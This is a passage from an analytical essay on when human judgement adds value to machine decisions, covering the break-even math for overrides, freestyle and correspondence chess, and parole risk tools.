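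To see whether a person adds anything to a machine's decisions, we should compare the team with the machine alone, not with the person alone. Someone might make the right decision 70% of the time unaided and 85% of the time with advice from a machine that is right 90% of the time by itself. The advice helps him a great deal, but his involvement makes the results five percentage points worse than the machine's own. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies found that AI advice improved people's decisions mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were. Those people could have improved just by following the advice every time. In such cases, it is hard to see why a person is needed unless there is a legal or ethical reason to involve one.

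### How a much weaker partner can help

A player much weaker than a machine can still improve its results if he makes different mistakes and can tell when to overrule it. The Go program KataGo, for instance, loses to opponents who surround a ring of its stones. An amateur who knew this could let KataGo choose every move until an opponent tried the attack, then overrule it in time to save the ring. He would win games that KataGo would have lost, although he would have no chance against it in an ordinary game. He would contribute nothing against opponents who don't know the attack.

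*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people and AI models make different mistakes. It used 3,957 questions that come up in supervising AI systems, such as whether a chatbot was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The human answer was right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, but often on different questions.

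| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A chooser who always picked the right answer when either side had it would score 78.0%, almost 13 points better than Sonnet alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found room for improvement even where the gap in ability was much wider. The people in that study were right on 49.9% of questions and the AI on 68.9%, but on 8.9% of all questions the people were right and the AI was wrong.

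Real teams have to work out which answer to trust. The team's accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the share of questions on which the team replaces a wrong answer with a right one, minus the share on which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Xu and colleagues had a computer choose between the two answers based on each side's confidence. This gained only 0.4 points, partly because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and partners. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the teams averaged 0.3 points below whichever side was more accurate alone.

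Shared mistakes also limit what a person can add. If the people's mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's, they would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 21.7% of questions, instead of 12.7%. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared people with image-recognition programs on 4,800 images. The correlation between a person's judgements and a program's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs. This makes a person a more useful partner for a program than a second program of the same quality.

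Their mathematical model also shows how ability and correlation interact. Let *m* measure how well the machine distinguishes the right label from the wrong ones, relative to the noise in its judgement. Let *h* be the same measure for the person and *ρ* the correlation between them. If both have the same amount of noise, it follows from the model that an ideal combination of the two judgements increases *m*² by

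(*h* − *ρm*)² / (1 − *ρ*²).

With no correlation, even a person with very weak judgement adds something, but at a correlation of 0.4, a person whose *h* is 40% of *m* adds nothing, because the machine's judgement already includes everything useful in theirs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise finds that the conditions on correlated errors can be surprisingly strict, and that current AI models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting problems.

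Choosing well between two suggested moves is a separate skill from playing well. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated chess teams that paired an engine with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players. A third program chose whenever the two preferred different moves. When the partners were nearly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 per game. The team scored about 0.50 when a strong engine chose, and 0.80 when the chooser could simulate how the partners and the opponent would play the rest of the game. When Maia's partner was a much stronger engine, this idealised chooser still gained from Maia's advice, but the realistic ones did not. Maia's advice then mattered on only a few moves, and those were hard to identify.

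### The break-even condition

A short calculation shows how selective a person must be. Suppose the machine makes the wrong choice in a share *e* of decisions. The person catches a share *d* of these errors and corrects them, which improves a share *ed* of all decisions. He also overrides a share *f* of the machine's correct choices and replaces them with wrong ones, which spoils a share (1 − *e*)*f* of all decisions. Therefore

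marginal contribution = *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*,

and overriding helps only if

*f* < *ed* / (1 − *e*).

Suppose a machine errs in 2% of its decisions, and a person reviewing them corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct choices. In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 200 errors. The person corrects 100 of them, which raises accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, but also overrides 294 of the 9,800 correct choices, which lowers it by 2.9 points. Together they make 394 errors, nearly twice as many as the machine would make alone.

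This person could easily seem like a good supervisor, since he catches half the machine's errors and leaves 97% of its correct choices alone. To break even, he would have to cut his wrong overrides from 3% of the correct choices to about 1.0%. Even if he caught every error, he could wrongly override only about 2.0% of the correct choices before doing more harm than good.

| Machine's error rate | Break-even *f* for a person who catches half the errors | Wrong overrides he can afford |
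|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 1 in 8 correct choices |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1 in 18 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1 in 98 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

Rearranging the condition shows that a person improves a machine's decisions only while *e* is greater than *f* / (*d* + *f*), which is 5.7% for the person in the example. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which people overrode 35.1% of incorrect AI recommendations and failed to adopt 18.4% of correct ones. At those rates, they would improve only a machine that was wrong more than about 34% of the time.

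The person's rates will probably change as the machine improves. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers *d*, but he may also learn to trust it more and override it less, which lowers *f*. If the machine's error rate falls from 2% to 0.1% and he still catches half of the errors, he must override its correct choices about 20 times less often to keep breaking even.

### What the condition assumes

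The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If the errors a person corrects would have done 100 times as much harm as the ones he introduces, he can make 100 times as many wrong overrides before doing more harm than good. If the machine errs 0.1% of the time and he catches half of its errors, the limit on wrong overrides rises from 0.05% to 5%. This is a good reason to have a person watch for rare disasters, if he can recognise them.

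The formula also assumes that the human repairs every error he catches. A chess player may sense that an engine's move is bad but replace it with another losing move. If he finds a good replacement only half the time, the limit on *f* is halved.

On the other hand, it counts every wrong override as harmful. Chess positions often offer several moves that keep the game-theoretic value, and replacing one with another does no damage. If only a tenth of a player's unnecessary overrides change the value, he can make ten times as many for the same harm.

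Small error rates also add up over a game. A player who replaces 0.5% of the engine's correct moves with mistakes will do so at least once in about 18% of 40-move games. His results may suffer less than this suggests, because an opponent doesn't always punish a mistake.

### Why extra knowledge can make a team worse

A person who has information the machine lacks can make its decisions worse on average only if he uses that information badly, because he can always leave the machine's choice alone.

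Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse one way a human contribution can be worth nothing. People often treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not before any tests. A blood test then favours the disease by 4 to 1, and a scan counts against it by 6 to 1. A machine that has both results puts the odds at 4 to 6, a 40% chance of disease. The doctor has seen only the blood test. If he treats the machine's estimate as separate evidence and combines it with the blood test, he counts that test twice, gets odds of 16 to 6 (a chance of about 73%), and overrides the machine.

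In the model, if the machine keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the machine alone eventually makes the best decisions. If the person and the machine share little evidence, there is first a period when the team does better than either alone. If they share a great deal, the best decision-maker changes from the person alone to the machine alone, with no period when the team is best. These conclusions assume that people don't learn, and a doctor who knew which results the machine had used could avoid counting them twice.

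A person's confidence is not enough to justify an override either. Suppose he is 95% sure of his answer in each of 100 cases, and he is right in 95 of them. If the machine agrees with him in those 95 and disagrees in the other five, he will be wrong every time he overrides it, even though his confidence is accurate over all 100 cases.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for yes-or-no decisions. It considers fixed rules for combining the probabilities given by two or more calibrated partners, meaning that events a partner calls 95% likely happen 95% of the time. A rule that never does worse than the least accurate partner, whatever the situation, must essentially always follow the same partner, except when another is completely certain.

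This guarantee is demanding, and a rule without it can still work well in a particular field, especially if there are records of who was right when the person and the machine disagreed. Without such records, the theorem supports letting the person correct only obvious errors, as the amateur does when watching for surrounded rings.

A weak partner can also do harm when both partners are human. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment in which pairs of people made perceptual judgements together, and the researchers made the task much noisier for one member of each pair. The pairs did worse than their better member in one condition but not in another.

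### Solved games and opponents who make mistakes

If a program follows a solution that covers every position it meets, *e* is zero and the person's contribution is −*f*. He cannot improve the guaranteed result, so the best he can do is avoid harmful overrides. The same would be true with an engine that happened to play perfectly without a proof, although nobody would know it was perfect. He also cannot help a machine whose errors he cannot recognise, because *d* is then zero.

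In a weakly solved game, a person may still help after the opponent makes a mistake, because the solution guarantees only the value of the starting position. In the counter game, for example, anyone who knows the multiple-of-three rule could overrule a program that was about to miss a win after its opponent's mistake.

That override is safe because the rule is proved. A checkers player who overrides the program because he thinks it has missed a win risks losing a game that it would have drawn. Once ten or fewer pieces remain, he can check the databases to see whether he is right, but by then the program can find the win without him. A program that has followed a semi-strong solution from the start never misses a win.

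Even a strong solution doesn't show which of two equally good moves a human opponent will find harder. Suppose two moves both lead to a draw with perfect play, but a particular opponent later makes a losing mistake in 5% of games after the first and 20% after the second. A player who makes no mistakes would average 0.525 points per game with the first move and 0.60 with the second. Someone who knows the opponent could therefore improve a perfect program's average score while still guaranteeing at least a draw.

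Grandmasters now use this idea when they prepare for games. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that younger players choose lines that engines rate as equal or slightly worse but that opponents are less likely to know. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship, Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa won with a move that engines had long considered flawed. Peter Leko, a former championship challenger who was commentating, said he hadn't seen it in 25 years. Hikaru Nakamura tried a similar surprise at the same event and drew. Two games are too few to show how well the method works, but the reasoning is sound.

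A move with a lower engine rating doesn't necessarily give up the game-theoretic value. If it does turn a draw into a loss, it is no longer perfect play, and the player is betting that his opponent won't find the right reply. That bet can still improve his average result. In the example above, a move that wins if the opponent misses the right reply and loses if he finds it would score better on average than the first drawing move when the opponent finds the reply less than 47.5% of the time.

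Engines could also set problems for human opponents. Maia correctly predicts a person's move more than half the time, so an engine could combine such predictions with its own analysis to look for moves that people would find difficult to answer.

### Other senses of "worthless"

A positive contribution may still cost more than it is worth. If a person spends two minutes on each of 10,000 decisions and prevents 50 more errors than he causes, the work takes 333 hours, or nearly seven per error avoided. At $30 an hour, each error avoided costs $200, which is worth paying to prevent a wrong diagnosis but not a misfiled photograph. Spending longer on each decision may not help, since Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people took did not consistently make their answers more accurate.

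Someone who cannot improve any of a machine's moves may still have helped to build it. The calculation of marginal contribution leaves this out because it takes the machine as given. Schaeffer's team wrote the programs that solved checkers, even though no override by its members could improve on the draw that the proof guarantees. The researchers who exposed KataGo's weakness contributed to later versions by giving its developers something to train against.

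People also play games for reasons other than getting the best possible result. *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (Polgar and Rubik, 2026), by a chess grandmaster and the inventor of the Rubik's Cube, argues that as AI gets better at solving problems, people risk losing the experience of thinking, experimenting, failing and discovering. People who want to find an answer themselves don't get that experience when a machine supplies it.

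A person who adds nothing to a decision doesn't necessarily lose their job. Economists explain why with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to show how two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. The gains depend on how much of one good each country must give up to produce another.

Imagine a chess school whose machine can analyse 1,000 games or write 20 lesson plans in an hour, while a teacher can analyse one game or write two plans. If the teacher spends an hour writing two plans, he gives up one analysis but frees the machine for six minutes, in which it can analyse another 100 games. The school gains from employing him even though the machine is better at both tasks and he would only make its analyses worse by overriding them.

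This works only while machine time is scarce, and it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. An hour of the teacher's work saves six minutes of machine time. If the school can rent unlimited machine time at $5 an hour, it has no reason to pay him more than 50 cents an hour, unless his lesson plans are better or its pupils prefer a human teacher.

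## Human-computer teams in chess

Kasparov played the first Advanced Chess match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. Advanced Chess was Kasparov's name for games in which both players consult an engine but make the final decisions themselves. He hoped it would produce "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". Donald Michie, who suggested the term "strongly solved", had proposed a similar partnership in 1972. Kasparov and Topalov both used the engine Fritz 5. They played six games, with an hour each per game, and drew the match 3–3.

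The match could not show what either man added to Fritz, because Fritz never played without them. Chess organisers have hardly ever tested a team's engine alone on the same hardware, so most of the evidence about human help is indirect.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov recalls that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered, each with several computers, but according to *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a blog post on Chess.com, the winners were two amateurs with three ordinary computers.

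Kasparov concluded that the way people work with their machines matters more than how well they play chess. He repeated the point in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017). He said that a weak player with a machine and a better process is superior to a very powerful machine and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process. Process here includes choosing which positions to give the engine and deciding when to trust or overrule its answer.

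A single tournament is weak evidence for a general rule like this. If 30 equally good teams enter, one of them will still win, and people will look for the secret of its success. The amateurs also had three computers and could divide the work between two people, so their process was not the only thing that might have helped them.

This one result is enough to show that a team can win such an event without a grandmaster. Arno Nickel, a German correspondence player, provided another example in the same year. His ordinary tournament rating has never been above 2128, hundreds of points below a typical grandmaster's, but he won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer, in a match that lasted many months.

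### What the winning teams did

The 2005 tournament was the first of eight that the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored up to 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein report that a human-machine team won every time, although engines were already superhuman. But some of the winners had unusually good machines. The winner of the second tournament, who played as Zorchamp, used Hydra. Vasik Rajlich, who won the third and the sixth, wrote Rybka, which dominated other engines for several years. Their teams might have done nearly as well without any human decisions.

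*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that the human players contributed by choosing openings, managing the clock, analysing critical lines in advance and using their knowledge of how particular kinds of position tend to develop. Their lead over the engines was larger in tournaments where everyone played everyone than in open tournaments, where players learned at short notice whom they would face. This suggests that much of their contribution was preparation before the game.

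Human-computer teams could exploit the way engines played openings. Engines usually play their first moves from a stored collection called an opening book. Someone who knows the book can look for a line that leads the engine into a bad position, then steer the game there. An engine playing alone will follow the book until it runs out of stored moves.

Human players also compared engines. If two strong programs recommend different moves, at least one of them may be wrong, and the position probably deserves more time. Even without knowing which program is right, the player can enter each move, let both programs analyse what follows, and see whether they then agree.

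A game from a 2014 tournament shows how people can direct an engine's search, and how easily they can miss the chance to do so. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had to choose between a queen check and a rook move that led to an equal ending. The check would have won, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw. Günes trusted them and played the rook move after three and a half minutes.

Nickel reports that the engine Houdini later needed 80 minutes on a four-core computer to rate the check even slightly above other moves, while Stockfish found it in three minutes. When someone entered the check and the three obvious moves after it, Stockfish took only about half a minute to find the key idea of giving up a rook for an advantage that appeared about ten moves later. Günes could therefore have found the win by taking the engine a few moves down a line it had rated as equal. His opponent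 had noticed the danger while waiting, because his own engine, Komodo, was analysing the check.

Results from a few tournaments depend heavily on luck, so the quality of individual moves is also useful evidence. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used Stockfish 4 to examine 850 performances by players in the PAL tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. (A performance is one player's moves in one event, or in one ten-game part of a long match.) Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move. When Regan ranked performances by average error size instead, freestyle players took slightly less than half of the top places.

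The second measure is probably more relevant, because it does not penalise a player for choosing an equally good alternative. A team that consults several engines may also agree more often with another engine without making smaller errors. But the engines with the smallest errors had more time, since they were playing test matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while the PAL players had 60 to 90 minutes per game plus a few seconds per move. Regan's figures are therefore less clear evidence than the tournament victories that humans made a real contribution in those years.

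### Choosing between two partners

Some freestyle players said they won partly because they knew their engine's strengths and weaknesses. Shoresh and Loewenstein used their simulated teams to test whether an expert chess player is the best judge of these. Each team paired Maia, which played like a person rated about 1900, with Leela, an engine that learned entirely from games against itself. Neither searched ahead. When they chose different moves, a third program decided between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish, starting from 500 openings and playing each once as White and once as Black.

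| Who chooses the move | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Maia plays alone | 0.40 |
| Leela plays alone | 0.35 |
| A stronger Stockfish searching 1 ply | 0.48 |
| The same Stockfish searching up to 15 ply | 0.50 at best |
| A network trained on the team's own games | 0.54 |
| A program that simulates the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The fourth chooser was far better at chess than either partner. Playing its own moves, it would have scored 0.94 at 15 ply. Yet searching 15 ply instead of one hardly improved its choices between Maia's moves and Leela's. The researchers suggest this was because it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when in fact Maia and Leela would. Such a rating can favor a sacrifice that wins only if the next five moves are exactly right, even when a partner will miss the second.

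The trained network did better, even though it was never taught the rules or shown the two suggested moves. To train it, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played out the game after each suggestion and recorded which one led to the better result. The network learned which partner's move to choose in each kind of position. It also seems to have learned something about chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack.

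These results fit Kasparov's view that a good operator need not be a great player. They are less encouraging for teams of humans and modern engines, because neither the expert nor the trained network helped once Leela was much stronger than Maia. When the gap was smaller, both improved on Leela alone, and the expert did better than the network. No people took part in these experiments, so they cannot show how well a skilled operator would have chosen.

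### The dispute over when the advantage ended

The economist Tyler Cowen presented freestyle chess in his book *Average Is Over* as evidence that people who work well with machines can outperform machines alone. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he reported that members of a chess engine forum thought this might no longer be true. In the stages he described, the person at first makes a real contribution, then needs more and more time to improve on the machine, and finally contributes nothing or makes its play worse.

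The stage depended on the time limit:

- **Thirty or sixty seconds per game.** People had been unable to add anything for some time.
- **Ninety minutes per game.** Teams had been better than engines in about 2008, but some forum members thought that this had ended by 2013.
- **A day per move.** People still helped.

A player with 90 minutes and 15 extra seconds per move has less than two minutes per move in a 60-move game. In that time the player must read the engine's analysis, decide which line to examine, enter it and wait for an answer. An engine that plays alone can spend nearly all of its time searching and can continue while its opponent thinks. With five days per move, the same human work takes a negligible part of the time, and the person can test hundreds of ideas. Engines also benefit from more time, but an engine that stays on the wrong line may gain little from another day.

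Cowen expected most kinds of human help to become harder as engines improved, including narrowing the search, managing the clock and laying traps in the opening. He thought noticing where engines disagree might remain useful for longer, although people would have to look deeper to find serious disagreements and would find it harder to decide which engine was right. Players once knew that one program was weak in blocked positions and another strong in endings, but such differences become less obvious as programs approach perfect play. Cowen said people had stopped adding anything in checkers because the game was solved, and he thought chess was approaching the same point without being solved.

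The Freestyle Battle 2014, which began three months later, was the nearest thing to a direct test. Before each round, the 30 invited players could decide whether to play as a team with their engines or let an engine play alone. They had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Nickel, who ran the tournament, reported the results after 18 of the 29 rounds.

| Engine playing alone | Games against teams | Teams' points | Engine's points |
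|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 27 | 21 |
| Houdini | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Komodo | 5 | 2½ | 2½ |
| Cryptic, a private engine on powerful hardware | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 96 | 53½ | 42½ |

The teams scored 55.7%, but with only 96 games the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the lead could be due to chance. They also had White in 54 of the games. If they had played White and Black equally often and scored at the same rate with each, their total would have been about 54%. They won 24 games, 20 of them with White. Nickel concluded that the human advantage lay mainly in the opening and almost vanished when a team gained no edge there.

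Hardware makes the comparison harder to interpret. Most participants used two computers for analysis, so a team could have more computing power than the engine it faced. Cryptic ran on some of the strongest machines in the tournament, and the teams only broke even against it. Extra hardware may have given the teams their lead over the other engines, or human help may have made up for weaker hardware against Cryptic. Only matches on equal machines could separate these explanations.

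Chess.com's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* describes an even more lopsided test, in which Hikaru Nakamura played Stockfish with help from an old version of Rybka on a 2008 laptop. Rybka was rated about 200 points below Stockfish. The Elo formula predicts a score of only 24% for an engine that far behind, so Nakamura could have improved Rybka's results considerably and still lost.

In 2017 an engine playing alone finished first in the Ultimate Challenge, another freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-machine team came third. This result is no more conclusive than the amateurs' victory in 2005, for the same reasons, but it fits the trend that Cowen described.

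avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's verdict that the era of successful teams in chess lasted "barely a decade". Branwen thought it would have been shorter still if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue, or if freestyle tournaments had continued. He considered it irresponsible to have offered such teams as reassurance about jobs, since engines were obviously going to keep improving. For games of about 90 minutes, his estimate is reasonable. The first PAL tournament took place eight years before Cowen's post, and Kasparov's match in León fifteen years before it.

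Branwen also wrote that people were useful partners in Go for at most a year and then became liabilities. This is too strong, because years later a person who could recognise KataGo's weakness with surrounded stones could still have prevented some of its losses.

Kasparov disagreed with the pessimists. In April 2017, Cowen asked him whether a person with a set of programs was still better than the strongest single program, and he answered, "There's no doubt about it." He said he would probably bet on a good operator with two or three machines against Rybka Cluster, a version of Rybka that ran on many computers. But Nickel had already described Rybka as out of fashion in 2014. Kasparov mentioned no recent results, and a win over an older engine would not have shown that such teams were still better than the strongest program.

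The better argument for a continuing human role was that, if people need time to improve on an engine, their help should stay useful longest in slow games, where they have days to think.

### World championship finals by correspondence

Correspondence players send each other moves over months or years, formerly by post and now through a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In its world championship finals, 17 players each play 16 games, usually with 50 days for every ten moves. That is about 4,000 times as long per move as players had in the 2014 freestyle tournament.

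Correspondence chess events had many decisive games before strong engines existed. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship three points ahead of the field, with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards himself won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. When he recently checked his old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

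ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* and *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final* give every result for the finals that began in 2009 and 2015. The Spectator describes the 32nd final, which Edwards won. The table leaves out three games in the 24th final that ended by default and all 16 games of a player in the 32nd who appears to have forfeited nearly all of them.

| Final | Began | Games | Games with a winner | Share |
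|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | 133 | 32 | 24% |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 13 | 10% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 120 | 2 | 2% |

One of the two decisive games in the 32nd final was Sergey Osipov's ordinary win against Thomas Schwetlick. Edwards won the other because his opponent apparently made a clerical error when entering a move. Edwards's only other win was against the player who forfeited. He drew his remaining 14 games and became world champion.

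The next final began in 2022. In the forum discussion *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws by late November 2023 and joked that 17 copies of Stockfish were playing. Another member, Uri Blass, replied that he would not be surprised if the only win came from somebody copying an engine's move wrongly. A month later there were nine wins, but only because the finalist Aleksandr Dronov had died and his opponents had received the points. *World Correspondence Chess Championship* lists ten joint champions for that final. Players who had already drawn with Dronov could not get a win this way, so the order in which games finished may have helped decide who shared the title.

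By then, even a large difference in rating mattered little. Theo Schmidt, the lowest-rated player in the 29th world championship final, was rated 2358, while his opponents averaged about 2580. The Elo formula predicts that he would score three and a half points from 16 games, but he scored six and a half and lost only three games. He may have been better than his rating, and one player's result is weak evidence.

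### How the organisers responded

With so few wins, the federation had trouble ranking the players. The 24th final broke ties with the Sonneborn-Berger system. It adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those he drew with, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more. The system cannot separate players who draw every game. In the 29th final, three players did so, and each finished with 8 points and a Sonneborn-Berger score of 64.

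A player who draws all 16 of his games in a final always gets a tiebreak score of 64, however well the individual opponents do. The final's 136 games distribute 136 points. He has 8 of them, so his opponents have the other 128, and his tiebreak score is half of that.

By the 29th final, the federation used a different rule, which favours the player with more wins. It also let players claim a result as soon as the six-piece tablebases gave one, which left nothing for people or engines to decide in those endings. Edwards writes that the federation's 2023 congress in Amsterdam considered a new tiebreak to encourage more competitive play. He thought it was somewhat promising.

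Organisers have changed the time limits too. An ICCF tournament that started in June 2024 had a fixed length of 700 days. Each player began with 50 days in reserve and received five more for each of the first 50 moves, and nobody could stop the clock to take leave. Players who tied for first place would share the prize. These rules make an event finish on time without making games easier to win.

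The problem also affects qualification. Blass pointed to one event whose top two finishers were supposed to advance to a world championship final, but all games except one had ended in draws.

### What a recent champion contributed

Edwards describes three of his games to show what a person could still do. In the first, the standard book on the opening recommended castling, and engines of the time also chose it because it left White a pawn ahead. But Black could then block the position completely and draw. Edwards instead played a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. He says engines could not calculate far enough ahead to judge that ending correctly, but a hard-working person could.

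In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, with a move he had prepared before the game started. The move appeared to lose a piece at a shallow search depth, but a longer analysis showed that White would win, and Edwards confirmed this with an engine. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and chose a different move.

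The third game shows how much harder such wins became. In the 32nd final, Edwards tried for months to beat Osipov, who played Black, with a four-step plan to provoke him into advancing one pawn all the way down the board and then attack on the other side. Osipov had a safe position and could wait. By move 71 the pawn had moved far enough to encourage Edwards, but he calculated that forcing it further would take so long that Osipov could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

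The Spectator reports that Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and failed. He thinks this kind of slow manoeuvring may be the main remaining hope for human players. Engines search from move to move, and may not find a plan that succeeds only after 50 moves. But in a correspondence game, the other side also includes a person who could notice the plan.

His account of his own wins is not a controlled test, because he chose examples in which his ideas worked. A modern engine might also find the prepared moves without him. Still, the two earlier games are good evidence that a person with enough time could improve on the engines of that period.

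### What a draw can hide

Chess remains unsolved, but differences between the 16 human partners in the 32nd final produced at most one ordinary win in 120 games. Human help can therefore stop noticeably affecting results long before anyone proves a game's value.

It is harder to tell whether that help has fallen to zero. Every finalist could use an engine, so the finals compare teams with other teams. If each person saved their engine from one loss in every 50 games, nearly all the games could still be draws, and nobody would see the avoided losses. An engine playing alone in the same final might then do worse than the teams. There may have been such an effect in the 2014 freestyle tournament, where 72.5% of games between two teams were draws, compared with 61% of games between a team and an engine playing alone. But engines have improved a great deal since then, and no recent final has included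 one without a human partner.

The effect could also be real but too small to detect. If a person's ideas turned one draw in a hundred into a win, his average score would rise by half a percentage point, and he would have an 85% chance of finishing a 16-game final without a single win from those ideas. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, he would need to play about 300 games, or 19 finals, and the 29th final took more than three years.

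If chess is a draw with perfect play, even good ideas can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. Edwards may have set Osipov problems that would have defeated an unaided grandmaster, but Osipov had an engine and solved them. Edwards received half a point, the same as if they had agreed to a draw after 20 dull moves.

Human mistakes are easier to see. In the 32nd final, a wrongly entered move decided one game, and all the finalists' good ideas together also decided one. An engine connected directly to the server would not have entered the wrong move. When errors are this rare, a person who checks an engine's moves for months has to be extremely careful when entering them.

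## From board games to automated decisions

Engines improved until their human partners in chess stopped making a measurable difference to results, and some writers expect the same in medicine, the courts and war. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* predicts that machines will slowly replace people "decision by decision" unless people learn to intervene much less often. Extending the chess result to other decisions requires four premises:

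1. The goal is fixed and everyone agrees on it.
2. The machine has all the information that bears on the decision.
3. The rules are known and do not change.
4. The machine's choices are perfect, or so close to perfect that overriding them does more harm than good.

If all four are true, nobody can expect to improve the machine's decisions by overriding them. The rules of checkers and chess guarantee the first three. A proof establishes the fourth for checkers, at least for a program that follows the proof from the starting position. For chess there is only evidence, such as the long runs of draws in correspondence finals. Parole decisions have neither the guarantees nor the proof.

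| Premise | Checkers | Chess | Parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Set by the rules | Set by the rules | People weigh safety and liberty differently |
| Complete information | Set by the rules | Set by the rules | The file leaves things out |
| Fixed rules | Set by the rules | Set by the rules | Laws and populations change |
| Near-perfect choices | Proved | Supported by results | Hard to test, because results take years |

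When a premise is false, the machine usually makes more errors, but a person still has to meet the break-even condition to be useful.

### Who chooses the goal

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early statistical tool that the sociologist Ernest Burgess built in the 1920s for parole decisions in Illinois. Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, then added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

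These figures estimate a prisoner's risk, but they don't show how much risk is acceptable. Let *q* be the chance that a prisoner with a certain record will reoffend, *C* the harm done by a new crime, and *H* the harm of holding someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Releasing him has an expected cost of *qC*, and holding him has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*H*. Release is therefore better when

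*q* < *H* / (*C* + *H*).

If a new crime is as bad as keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, the parole board should release anyone whose risk of reoffending is below 50%. If a new crime is four times as bad, the limit falls to 20%. A man with a 30% risk would be released under the first policy but not the second. The board cannot determine which policy is right from data about past prisoners.

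Recht calls this "metrical determinism". Once someone has chosen how to score decisions, the best decision for each group of people with the same record follows from the score and the group's past results. Forecasters, for example, often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens in a share *q* of cases, someone who always predicts *p* will average

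*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so nobody with the same information can do better than predicting the group's past rate, provided the rate stays the same. For this reason, Recht calls the contest between statistics and human judgement "a rigged game". Judging decisions by their average results already favours statistical methods.

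A machine can also score very well on a measure that reflects the wrong goal. Official records show which parolees the authorities caught, not which ones committed crimes. A tool that predicts those records perfectly might rate people from places with fewer police as safer than they are. A parole officer who noticed this could make better decisions by overriding the tool, although the overrides would look like errors when checked against the records.

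Correcting the goal once would be more efficient than relying on each officer to correct it in every case. Officers also have their own goals, and some have prejudices. Burgess hoped his score would make parole fairer and less political by limiting officers' discretion. The lack of an agreed goal is therefore a better reason to let people choose and revise what the machine optimises than to let them override individual decisions.

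But somebody has to notice when the goal is wrong, and people often notice this in an individual case. Recht points out that doctors and trial judges consider benefits that the statistical evaluation leaves out. If an organisation records their reasons for overriding the machine and looks for patterns, it can find out what its measure is missing.

### The professor's broken leg

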